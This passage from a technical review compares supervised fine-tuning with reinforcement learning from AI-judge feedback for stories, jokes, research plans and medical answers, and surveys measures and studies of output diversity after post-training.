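The SFT model learned the style of the reference plans, even their usual opening word, but began to ignore explicit requirements in the goal. The reference plans met twice as many criteria as the untrained policy's plans, so weak references can't fully explain this. The problem may also arise because the teacher had read each paper and the policy had not, so the policy learned to produce specific-sounding decisions without the information that justified them. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the policy is rewarded only for plans it can write from the goal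 alone.

This collapse is not typical of SFT on research plans. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on reference plans built from the methods and experiments of papers, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 22.2 to 23.1. Their full procedure, which ended with reinforcement learning on rubric scores, gained 5.6 points. A language model graded these results too, so for research plans, human raters have compared the trained policy only with its starting point.

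### Stories and greetings

Experiments on creative writing are newer and vary more in quality. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare d-RLAIF directly with SFT on human-written examples. The models had to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story after one event had changed. In one story, Kimmy is on a trip to Paris and looks forward to the museums. In the changed version, her plane crashes and kills everyone on board.

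The SFT policies were trained on endings written by crowd workers, while the d-RLAIF policies were trained using only the prompts. Selene, an 8-billion-parameter judge model, scored the d-RLAIF policies' endings using the plot stages described by the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov, from an initial balance through a disruption to a new balance. GRPO used the scores for 16 endings per prompt to update the policies.

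One annotator compared story endings from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained with d-RLAIF and the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without knowing which model had written which. The annotator preferred the d-RLAIF ending for 36 of 50 prompts (72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%). Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but the annotator was also an author of the paper and might have recognized the SFT endings because they often copy the original story.

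This copying seems to be the main reason SFT lost. After the crash, the SFT model's story continued with the passengers eager to see museums and ended with Kimmy "very excited". Crowd workers often changed only a few words of the original ending, so a policy can predict most of the tokens in the edited ending by repeating the original. The changed words determine whether the story makes sense, but they contribute little to the average loss.

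Scores from Gemini 3 Flash on the full test set of 1,871 prompts fit this account. On a three-point scale for logic, Llama scored 2.74 before training, 2.32 after SFT and 2.79 after d-RLAIF. Most of d-RLAIF's advantage over SFT in logic therefore came from SFT lowering the score. The crowd workers' endings used for SFT scored 2.88, higher than either policy's, so Llama did not learn from SFT what made them good. Selene's ratings of logic had no measurable correlation with people's, so its judgments probably taught the policy little about logic.

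A story that must follow from a changed event is also easier to judge than most fiction, because a contradiction is clearly a fault. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) worked on longer and freer stories. They started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on 30 billion tokens of story-related text. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, with outlines and character profiles that other models had reconstructed, and then continued training with GRPO. In each group of stories, one was the reference, and each of the others received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and -1 if not.

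On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the final model to its SFT starting point 72.4% of the time and preferred the starting point 17.5% of the time, with 10.1% ties. Excluding ties, the final model won about 81% of comparisons. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 59.1% to 25.4%. The SFT examples were professional fiction, so poor writing by the teacher is a less likely explanation for the gain over SFT than in the Reddit experiment. But the experiment didn't include an SFT run with a similar amount of extra effort.

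The experiment was also not pure d-RLAIF, because its judge was trained on preference data. Professional screenwriters labeled more than 4,000 pairs of stories for this training, which also used pairs where several strong models agreed. The judge matched screenwriters' preferences on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with only a prompt.

This extra accuracy seems to have improved the policy. Li and colleagues trained another policy with the same method but used a conventional reward model, which matched the screenwriters on only 54.1% of pairs. Annotators preferred the policy trained with the more accurate judge 62.7% of the time. Only that judge wrote out its reasoning, which may also account for some of the difference.

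*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) compared policies trained with an AI judge to write short Chinese greetings, with and without a prior SFT stage on greetings. Human experts gave the policy trained directly with the judge scores of 95.0% and 92.4% in two evaluations, and the policy that went through SFT first scored 93.0% and 90.2%. The differences are small, and a small model can already write a passable greeting. SFT on a task adds less before reinforcement learning when the policy can already produce acceptable text.

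## Comparisons that give imitation an equally strong teacher

A policy trained on AI feedback can beat its SFT baseline because reinforcement learning may be a better way to learn than imitation, or because the judge may apply a better standard for answers than the writers of the examples did. Most experiments with human raters can't separate these explanations, because the examples came from Reddit users, crowd workers or novelists rather than the judge. A natural check is to have the same strong model write the examples and judge the policy's outputs.

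### GPT-4 and Claude as both judge and teacher

Sharma and colleagues ran this check in 2024. They took single-turn requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same requests. This gave them three possible teachers. They also used GPT-4 and Claude as judges. They trained the policies from pretrained Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek models.

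Training with AI feedback had two stages. The policy first learned from a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, the judge compared one answer from the policy with one from the teacher, and the policy trained on these preferences with DPO. The SFT-only policies used all the prompts for SFT. Llama 7B had learned almost as much from a tenth of the examples as from all of them, so the smaller SFT set did little harm to the feedback runs. For the same reason, more GPT-3.5 answers would hardly have improved the SFT-only policies, and any large improvement in them had to come from better answers.

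Sharma and colleagues tested the policies on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a model compares each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback added more than 10 points to the win rates of most policies. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat the two-stage policy for every base model. The runs with Claude showed the same pattern. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples for the first stage and judged in the second, feedback added little or nothing to SFT alone. They concluded that the gains from AI feedback came almost entirely from pairing a weak teacher with a stronger judge.

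They point out that their test should have favored feedback, since the same model judged with the same prompt in both training and evaluation. However, the test may also have favored imitation, because judges tend to prefer text that resembles their own, and SFT on GPT-4's answers produces such text. The win rates therefore can't separate the effect of better answers from the effect of sounding like GPT-4.

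### Swapping the preference data

Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the other models. Its own answers may have been too poor to learn from, or the model may have been unable to use feedback. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on comparisons of Mistral 7B's answers and Mistral 7B on comparisons of Llama 7B's.

| Policy | Trained on comparisons of Llama's answers | Trained on comparisons of Mistral's answers |
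|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved each win rate by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, while changing the model moved it by 23.5 points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to improve from feedback depends largely on what it learned in pretraining.

This result fits poorly with the explanation from their simplified bandit model, in which feedback fails because the student never samples good enough actions. If poor samples had been Llama's main problem, Mistral's better ones should have helped it more. But the swap may have been a weak test. If the swapped data was built the same way as in the other experiments, every pair also included an answer from GPT-3.5, so half of the text was the same in both datasets.

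### How far this applies to d-RLAIF

The main experiments used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so the judge never evaluated anything the policy wrote after its first stage. The comparison of OAIF with ordinary DPO suggests that this matters, since raters strongly preferred the policy that received fresh feedback. The conference version of Sharma and colleagues' paper adds experiments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new outputs during training, but its central comparisons still use DPO. The prompts were also general requests to an assistant, and a model graded all the answers.

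Two earlier results limit the conclusion further. Lee and colleagues improved a dialogue policy using a copy of its starting version as the judge. Imitating that same copy would have taught the policy nothing on average, because it would have been training on random samples of its own answers. In Goel and colleagues' research-plan experiment, SFT on a stronger teacher's plans made the policy worse, so a strong teacher doesn't guarantee that imitation will work.

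Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, and paid writers may not put much effort into their examples. A language model can write an answer as easily as it can compare two, and comparing may take more computation because the model has to process both. Their argument for imitation is therefore strongest where a model writes well. For fiction and jokes, models are unreliable judges and often write in a recognizable style, so it isn't obvious whether their answers or their scores are the better source to learn from.

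### A carefully selected set of jokes

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, put a lot of work into the SFT data before they tested feedback. The task was to write a joke about a news headline or a pair of words. Two teachers, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote jokes in six personas, each based on a theory of humor. For example, the Neurotic worries about a tiny detail, the Wordsmith looks for double meanings, and the Absurdist follows surreal logic. With four jokes per persona, each of the 1,200 prompts had 24 candidates. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the candidates for each prompt in pairs, and every joke's rating was calculated from these comparisons.

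Ajayi and Mitra trained the policy, Qwen 2.5 7B, with SFT on the ten highest-rated jokes for each prompt, using ten so that it would learn several styles of humor. They then continued training in two ways. One version used DPO on pairs of one joke from the top five and one from the bottom five. The other used O-GRPO, their offline variant of GRPO, which trains on all 24 jokes with weights based on their ratings.

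They tested the policies on 400 new prompts, ranging from odd facts to everyday complaints. Two judges compared the jokes, and only the first had helped select the training data.

| Model | Rating from Llama 3.3 70B | Rating from Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before training | 643 | 703 |
| After SFT | 1,128 | 1,132 |
| After SFT and DPO | 1,124 | 1,138 |
| After SFT and O-GRPO | 1,071 | 1,080 |
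| Kimi-K2, one of the teachers | 1,260 | 1,228 |

On the standard Elo scale, these ratings mean that the first judge would prefer the SFT policy to the untrained model about 94% of the time, but to the DPO policy only 50.6% of the time. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that optimizing for preferences adds little once the SFT data are varied and well chosen.

That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the SFT policy had already received AI feedback through the judge's choice of its training examples. DPO reused the judge's verdicts on the same pool of jokes. The policy also seems to have learned little from DPO. A DPO policy's loss is log 2, or about 0.69, before it moves away from its reference model, and the lowest loss in this run on held-out pairs was 0.74. If the reference was the SFT policy, as is usual, training had not made the policy any better at telling which joke the judge preferred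 in new pairs.

O-GRPO is even further from d-RLAIF. It never samples from the policy, and its weights are all positive, so it is weighted SFT on the teachers' jokes. A joke one standard deviation below its group's average gets about 14% as much weight as a joke one standard deviation above the average. Positive weights make every joke more likely, including the 14 per prompt that SFT had left out. That is a simpler explanation for the method's lower ratings than Ajayi and Mitra's, which is that the training signal mostly suppresses weak jokes.

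They avoided standard GRPO because comparing fresh jokes in pairs during training would have taken too much compute. Even ranking the fixed pool took about 132 node-hours on H100 GPUs, whereas the SFT run took seven minutes, so most of the compute for imitation went to judging.

The judge's preferences also changed the mix of jokes in the training data. The Neurotic wrote 17% of the candidates, but 24% of the SFT examples and 28% of the preferred jokes in the DPO pairs. The Wordsmith's corresponding shares were 17%, 9% and 5%.

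The human check was too small to settle any of this. Three graduate students judged 60 pairs of jokes, only five of which compared SFT with DPO. All three agreed on 19 pairs, and they would have agreed on about 15 by chance. The AI judge matched the majority on 35 pairs. Random guesses would match at least that many about one time in eight, though Ajayi and Mitra describe the result as well above chance.

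One further experiment shows that a skilled teacher is not enough. Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned the SFT policy on 998 jokes by a professional stand-up comedian, and its rating from the first judge fell from 1,128 to 666. They suggest the rating fell because the comedian wrote the jokes for live delivery. The AI judge may also have been biased against human jokes, but a policy can hardly learn to respond to a headline from jokes that depend on a performer's timing.

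### The same examples as a target or as a yardstick

Another way to separate the two explanations is to give both methods the same examples and change only how the policy learns from them. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, did this by turning SFT data into a reward. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and an embedding model converts each answer and the example answer into vectors that represent their meaning. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

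$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}$$

where $y$ is the policy's answer, $y^*$ is the example and $E$ is the embedding. Unlike in SFT, an answer can do well without using the same words as the example.

The experiments used three pretrained models and 100,000 examples sampled from each of two instruction datasets, Tulu and Infinity. The table gives the results with the larger of two embedding models. The first three columns of results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, and the last three are scores on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. In both tests, a model judges the answers.

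| Model and dataset | AlpacaEval: SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR | Creative writing: SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Tulu | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Tulu | 8.3 | 14.2 | 17.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 32B, Tulu | 14.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama 8B, Infinity | 14.9 | 10.8 | 30.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 7B, Infinity | 21.0 | 30.4 | 31.9 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
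| Qwen 32B, Infinity | 37.1 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

Reinforcement learning alone usually beat SFT, and combining the two beat SFT in every row. Since both methods had the same teacher, a better teacher can't explain the difference. The evaluator also was not used to compute the reward, which makes this test cleaner in that respect than the one by Sharma and colleagues.

The exception, Llama 8B on Infinity, supports the theoretical argument for starting with imitation. RLSR alone did worse than SFT, but using it after SFT doubled the win rate. The untrained Llama's answers averaged more than 26,000 characters, so there were probably few good ones for the reward to reinforce. On a separate test of explicit instructions, such as limits on length or format, Llama trained on Tulu scored 58% after SFT, 14% after RLSR and 66% after both. An answer can be very similar in meaning to the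 example and still ignore a required format.

The comparison favored RLSR in several ways. RLSR generated eight answers for every prompt, and Wang and colleagues did not give SFT equivalent extra compute. They adjusted the learning rate for each model family in RLSR but used a single rate for all SFT runs. The length correction also matters, because without it Qwen 32B trained on Tulu won slightly more comparisons after SFT (10.9%) than after RLSR (10.4%), whose answers were shorter. Most of the creative-writing scores are also so low that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

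More importantly for open-ended writing, similarity to an example is a poor measure of quality. If the example is a sad story about a doctor who lies to a boy about a needle, a dull retelling would probably get a higher reward than an excellent comic story about a surgeon who faints at a wedding. RLSR shows that a model can learn better from its own outputs than from copying tokens, but it keeps the single target that makes SFT awkward for open-ended writing.

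A judge that reads the example can use it less rigidly. Gunjal and colleagues made such a comparison in their rubric experiments. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. SFT on experts' answers scored 20.4%. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini's plain rating as the reward, which is d-RLAIF, scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge also saw the expert's answer, and reached 35.9% with rubrics that a model had written based on such answers.

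The expert answers helped far more when the judge used them as a reference than when the model was trained to imitate them. The 11.3-point gap between SFT and training with a judge that saw the expert answers is more informative than plain d-RLAIF's 3.5-point lead, because both methods had access to the experts' knowledge. But the training judge again graded the test, and an expert's answer may be good advice and still omit many items on HealthBench's rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues give few details of the SFT run, so its low score could also reflect poor tuning.

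Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to a fully matched test in *RLAR*. They collected GPT-5's answers to all their training prompts and used GPT-5's scores as the reward in one GRPO baseline. Fine-tuning the same policies on those answers would have completed the comparison. They mention an SFT setting with two passes over the training data, but their main results compare only different rewards. On UltraChat, a set of general conversations, training on GPT-5's scores raised Llama 3.1 8B from 69.0 to 71.3 and Qwen3 8B from 71.7 to 78.3. GPT-5 also graded this test, and average output length across the benchmarks grew by about a third or more.

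### Designing a fair test

A fair test would use one strong model as both teacher and judge, and start every policy from the same model and the same prompts. For story writing, five training methods would separate the main explanations:

1. SFT on one story per prompt from the strong model.
2. SFT on several of its stories per prompt, some of which the same model has selected as the best.
3. SFT on the policy's own stories, again with the strong model choosing the best ones.
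4. d-RLAIF with the strong model's scores.
5. SFT on the strong model's stories, followed by d-RLAIF.

If the second method matched the fourth, the strong model's stories and selections would be enough without reinforcement learning. If the third also matched the fourth, the policy could learn from its own best stories without the negative updates that reinforcement learning applies to bad ones. If the fifth clearly beat the others, that would support the combination that did best in most of the RLSR results.

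d-RLAIF can use more compute than SFT on the same prompts. Suppose d-RLAIF makes ten passes over 10,000 prompts and samples eight 500-token stories per prompt on each pass. The judge then scores 800,000 stories and reads 400 million tokens. If generating a token costs five times as much as reading one, the same money would buy 160,000 stories from the teacher, or 16 per prompt. Including the cost of sampling from the policy would allow still more SFT examples. Feng and colleagues report that one GRPO run with GPT-5 as the judge used about 120 million tokens, nearly 11,000 for each training prompt. Most SFT baselines receive one answer per prompt, so a test at equal cost could give very different results.

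The researchers should also tune both methods equally. They should use human ratings of the stories to choose the number of SFT passes, since held-out loss can be a poor guide. They should also compare the policies at several sampling temperatures, because reinforcement learning often makes a policy more predictable, and a lower temperature might give the SFT policy the same benefit without further training.

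Human raters should do the final comparison without knowing which policy wrote which story, and the analysis should account for story length. If one policy's true win rate is 55%, a test needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50%. The raters should also see several stories per prompt from each policy, since a set of ten would show whether a policy produces varied stories or repeats its best one.

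The test should include at least one student much weaker than the teacher and one nearly as strong. The weaker student can gain most from imitation, provided it can reproduce what the teacher writes. The stronger student has little to learn by copying the teacher, but a judge can still pick out its better stories. Developers of the most capable models face an extreme version of this second case, because there is no stronger model for theirs to imitate.

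## Measurements of output diversity

Raters who see one output per prompt can't detect repetition across outputs, so researchers sample several outputs for each prompt and measure how much they differ. The results depend heavily on what the measure counts. They also give little direct evidence about d-RLAIF, because most of these studies trained models on human preferences, a reward model or rewards based on checks that a program can run.

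### What the measures count

The oldest measures compare words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The doctor lied to the boy" and "The surgeon deceived the child" share no two-word sequences, so their distinct-2 is 1, the maximum, although they describe the same event. "The doctor saved the boy" and "The boy saved the doctor" describe opposite events, but only five of their eight two-word sequences are different, so their distinct-2 is 0.63. Distinct-n also tends to fall as outputs get longer and common phrases recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this by comparing the number of different sequences with the number expected in random text of the same length.

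Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many word sequences a text shares with reference texts. It compares each output with the others, so a higher score means more repetition. Like distinct-n, it misses paraphrases.

Embedding measures try to compare meaning. The score is the average distance between the outputs' embedding vectors. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it for $n$ texts as

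$$\mathrm{Div}(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of text $i$. The same paper warns that noisy or irrelevant text can also raise the score, so the outputs should first meet a basic standard of quality. Other papers leave out the division by 2, so their scores are not directly comparable.

Two sets of stories can also have the same average distance even if one contains far fewer different stories. Suppose a model tells two very different doctor stories five times each, and the distance between the two is 0.9. Of the 45 pairs, 25 combine different stories and the other 20 have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.5. Ten different stories that are all 0.5 apart have the same average.

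Counting distinct meanings avoids this problem. Researchers can cluster the outputs' embeddings or have a model decide which answers are equivalent. The Vendi Score computes a similar number from the pairwise similarities between outputs, without grouping them. It is 1 if all the outputs are identical and equals the number of outputs if they are all unrelated. It is hard to decide which outputs count as the same. A story in which a doctor lies about a needle and one in which she lies about a diagnosis could be one plot or two, and a stricter definition of sameness changes every model's count.

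### Counting only good answers

Random text would score very well on most of these measures. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, this is the number of distinct good outputs divided by the number of outputs sampled.

Suppose an SFT model and a judge-trained model each write ten stories about doctors. The SFT model writes nine distinct stories, four of them good, and the judge-trained model writes six distinct stories, five of them good. The SFT model is more varied by the share of stories that are distinct (0.9 against 0.6), but less varied by effective semantic diversity, which counts only the distinct stories that are good (0.4 against 0.5).

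The second comparison is more useful to a writer who wants several usable ideas, but its result depends on the threshold for a good story. If the writer wants only excellent stories, and the SFT model wrote two while the judge-trained model wrote one, the ranking of the two models reverses again. The result also depends on who decides which stories are good, and for fiction that is usually an AI judge.

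### SFT compared with preference training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first careful comparison of output diversity after SFT and RLHF. To test summarization, they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and trained the fine-tuned model further with PPO. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

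The RLHF summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT summaries by both EAD and embedding distance. A third measure, which uses a classifier to count how often outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries by EAD and embedding distance. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain the similarity across posts, so the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

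SFT generalized less well than RLHF, though mainly on the hardest test. GPT-4, used in place of human raters, scored RLHF above SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompts. On news articles, which neither summarizer had trained on, the quality of both fell by about the same amount. In a separate instruction-following experiment, RLHF's quality fell much less than SFT's when each prompt contained several steps.

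Kirk and colleagues found a meaningful difference in output diversity only for summaries. They found none between the instruction-following models, whose answers were longer and more open-ended. They suspect that their diversity measures, designed for short texts, failed to detect a difference there.

In a summarization experiment, a stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries, although in theory it should bring the policy back towards the SFT model's variety. Developers therefore can't count on the penalty alone to preserve variety.

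*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared an SFT version of LLaMA 7B with versions trained further from it using PPO, DPO and two related preference methods. PPO used a reward model, and the others learned from preference data. The diversity score, which averaged a word measure, an embedding measure and a classifier score, was similar for all the methods, including SFT, but the embedding measure alone showed differences. Averaging such measures can hide a change, because word variety can rise while variety of meaning falls.

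Shypula and colleagues found that pattern in stories. They compared SFT versions of published Llama and Tulu models with versions of the same models that were trained further with DPO or reinforcement learning. For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality and similarity of the stories. For 108 programming tasks, the prompt described only the input, so the model could write any program that accepted it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs were distinct if they gave different outputs.

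The table shows the difference between the preference-trained and SFT models in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the preference-trained models scored higher, and a difference of more than 0.8 in either direction is conventionally considered large.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (for programs, the share that ran) | 0.97 | 2.36 |
| Variety of word sequences | -0.83 | 1.48 |
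| Variety of program structure | -1.30 | – |
| Variety of meaning, ignoring quality | -1.86 | -2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.77 | 1.54 |

Preference training made programs less varied in form but made the wording of stories more varied. For both programs and stories, it reduced variety of meaning when all outputs were counted and increased it when only good outputs were counted. The reason is the same as in the invented example. Preference-trained models repeated themselves more among working programs, but so many more of their programs worked that they still produced more distinct ones.

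The result for programs is more convincing than the result for stories, because programs can be tested by running them, without a judge. But the standard for a good program was low, and the paper uses an odd formula to compare pairs of outputs. As printed, it counts a working program and a broken one as completely different, so a model that wrote the same working program five times, along with five broken programs, would score 0.56 out of 1.

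For stories there is no threshold at all. The score for a pair is

$$d(y_i, y_j) = V(y_i)\,V(y_j)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(y_i, y_j)\big)$$

where $V$ is the judge's quality rating and $\mathrm{Sim}$ its similarity rating, both from 0 to 1. Two stories with a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4 score 0.15. Two with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.26, even though they are more alike. Since the judge found the preference-trained models' stories much less varied, their higher score comes entirely from its quality ratings. AI judges tend to overrate the kind of prose that heavily trained models write, so readers might not see the same gain.

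The effects were larger for reinforcement learning alone, at 2.49 for programs and 2.76 for stories. But the reinforcement learning models in that comparison, all from the Tulu 3 family, had already been trained with DPO. Further reinforcement learning did not significantly increase effective diversity over DPO on programs, and increased it modestly on stories. Tulu 3 also used rewards that can be checked automatically, so these figures do not measure d-RLAIF.

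### Which stage of training loses variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through every stage of its training to find when variety disappeared, which comparing finished models doesn't show. Olmo 3 has two main versions, Think and Instruct. Think was trained to reason before answering, using about 2.3 million examples generated by two related teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct was trained to answer directly, using about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. A third group of models, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

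The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | -7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both main versions, and reinforcement learning changed little. This nearly reverses the usual account that SFT preserves diversity and reinforcement learning destroys it. The findings are compatible because Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with an SFT model rather than the pretrained model, so they could not measure the diversity that SFT had already removed.

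The paper attributes the difference between Think and Instruct to their examples, since a model that imitates two similar teachers can hardly be more varied than they are. But Instruct's SFT started from Think after SFT, not from the pretrained model, and the broader examples recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. This is good evidence that new examples can make a narrow model more varied, but the two versions don't give a clean comparison of narrow and broad data. They also ended with about the same variety, so broader SFT data may only delay the loss if DPO follows.

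In other settings, the benefits of more varied training examples may last longer. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on twelve solutions per puzzle or mathematics problem, either from twelve teachers or from one. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on solutions from twelve teachers solved more problems. Different solutions to a reasoning problem can reach the same checkable answer, so variety is useful there in a way that may not carry over to fiction.

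On story prompts, Olmo's pretrained model produced the equivalent of 6.9 unrelated stories in 16 attempts, by the Vendi Score. The final Think and Instruct models both scored about 2.6. For Think, the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Its stories became more alike even as their wording became more varied, so a word measure alone would have shown a large gain in diversity. An AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

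For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers separated useful narrowing from harmful narrowing by measuring diversity among correct outputs alone. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained under this measure, so nearly all of it came from removing mistakes. On a test of following explicit instructions, 83% remained. Using this measure for stories would require first deciding which stories are acceptable.

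The type of reward also affected variety. Among the RL-Zero models, the one rewarded for following instructions, such as rules about format, kept 99% of the pretrained model's variety. The one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%, and the mathematics models came in between. The paper concludes that more specific rewards narrow the output more. These figures probably understate the narrowing that a judge's preferences would cause, because a sad story and a funny one can satisfy a format rule equally well, while a judge may consistently prefer one of them. RL-Zero also wrote no better stories than the pretrained model, winning about 50% of comparisons, because its reward did not concern storytelling.

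In May 2026, Klypa and Cherednichenko confirmed the loss of diversity under SFT on a wider range of models. For open-ended prompts, they fine-tuned six general-purpose models from different families and tested them on story continuation, short creative instructions and NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that have many good answers. Three of the six had only been pretrained, so earlier alignment training could not obscure the effect in them.

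### Variety under a judge's scores

The role-playing experiments of Cao and colleagues come closest to measuring the output diversity of d-RLAIF. They trained their PPO and GRPO baselines directly on an AI judge's score from 0 to 5 for each answer, while their own method, PPR-GDE, compares outputs in pairs. The table shows the average number of clusters when a model's answers to one prompt are grouped by meaning.

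| Starting model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.28 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.08 | 1.97 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

Training on the judge's scores reduced the number of clusters by between 40% and 61%. For the 3B model with GRPO, the number of clusters fell by 40% but distinct-2 fell only from 0.67 to 0.64, so a word-level measure alone would again have shown little of the change.

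In one example, the model played an emperor, and the user asked which behavior society considers immoral. In all three GRPO answers the paper prints, the emperor condemned taking public property and deceiving one's family, in nearly the same words, and then added one more offense against the weak or the innocent.

Some of the lost variety was probably undesirable. The judge's scores for keeping to the character's style rose from 4.04 to 4.88 with GRPO on the 3B model, and out-of-character answers can easily form clusters of their own. The paper doesn't count distinct good answers, so it can't show whether effective semantic diversity rose or fell. It also has no SFT baseline. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, and further SFT on role-playing examples might have reduced their diversity too.

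### Training for variety

Several methods are designed to keep or restore variety during training. They differ in where the variety comes from and how much they reduce quality.

PPR-GDE's second reward, for diversity, scores the answers in each small subgroup by how far their embeddings are from the average. The farthest answer gets 1, the nearest gets 0, and the others get values in between. If the answers are all about equally far from the average, they all get 0. PPR-GDE produced 15%, 26% and 47% more clusters than GRPO on the three models, but its outputs were still less varied than the starting model's in every case.

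These gains combine the effects of the diversity reward and pairwise judging, which Cao and colleagues separated on the 3B model. Adding the diversity reward to pairwise judging raised the number of clusters from 1.84 to 2.27 and left the style score almost unchanged, but the score for sensible content fell from 2.81 to 2.60 out of 5.

The same reward worked badly when the judge scored each answer separately, as in d-RLAIF. The number of clusters jumped to 7.67, but the style score dropped to 4.22, not far above where it had started. This was probably because the judge gave many answers in a group the same whole-number score, so the diversity reward determined which answers training favored. A developer who adds such a reward to d-RLAIF would therefore need to set its weight carefully, and perhaps give it only to answers above a minimum score.

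*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces diversified DPO, a change to DPO that gives more weight to good stories that are unlike the others. It multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight that depends on how far the winning story is from all the other stories for that prompt. The data came from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that LitBench also used, and upvotes served as the human preference.

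For example, if four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 from the rest, subtracting the smallest and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. The policy learns most from pairs won by the most unusual story and nothing from those won by the most typical one.

Plain SFT on the Reddit stories produced the lowest-quality stories of any method, according to a model that predicts upvotes. Its stories were more varied than those of GPT-4o and other commercial models but less varied than people's. Ordinary DPO raised quality and either kept or reduced variety. Diversified DPO on Llama 3.1 8B kept most of that quality, and its stories were almost as varied in meaning as people's.

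Human raters compared sets of four stories, each reduced to a summary:

| Diversified DPO against | Had the best story | Was more varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The difference in quality from ordinary DPO was not statistically significant. Five of the paper's authors rated the sets without knowing which model had written each one, and they hardly agreed on which of the two DPO models was more varied. Summaries also hide weak prose and make plots easy to compare, which may favor a model with unusual plots.

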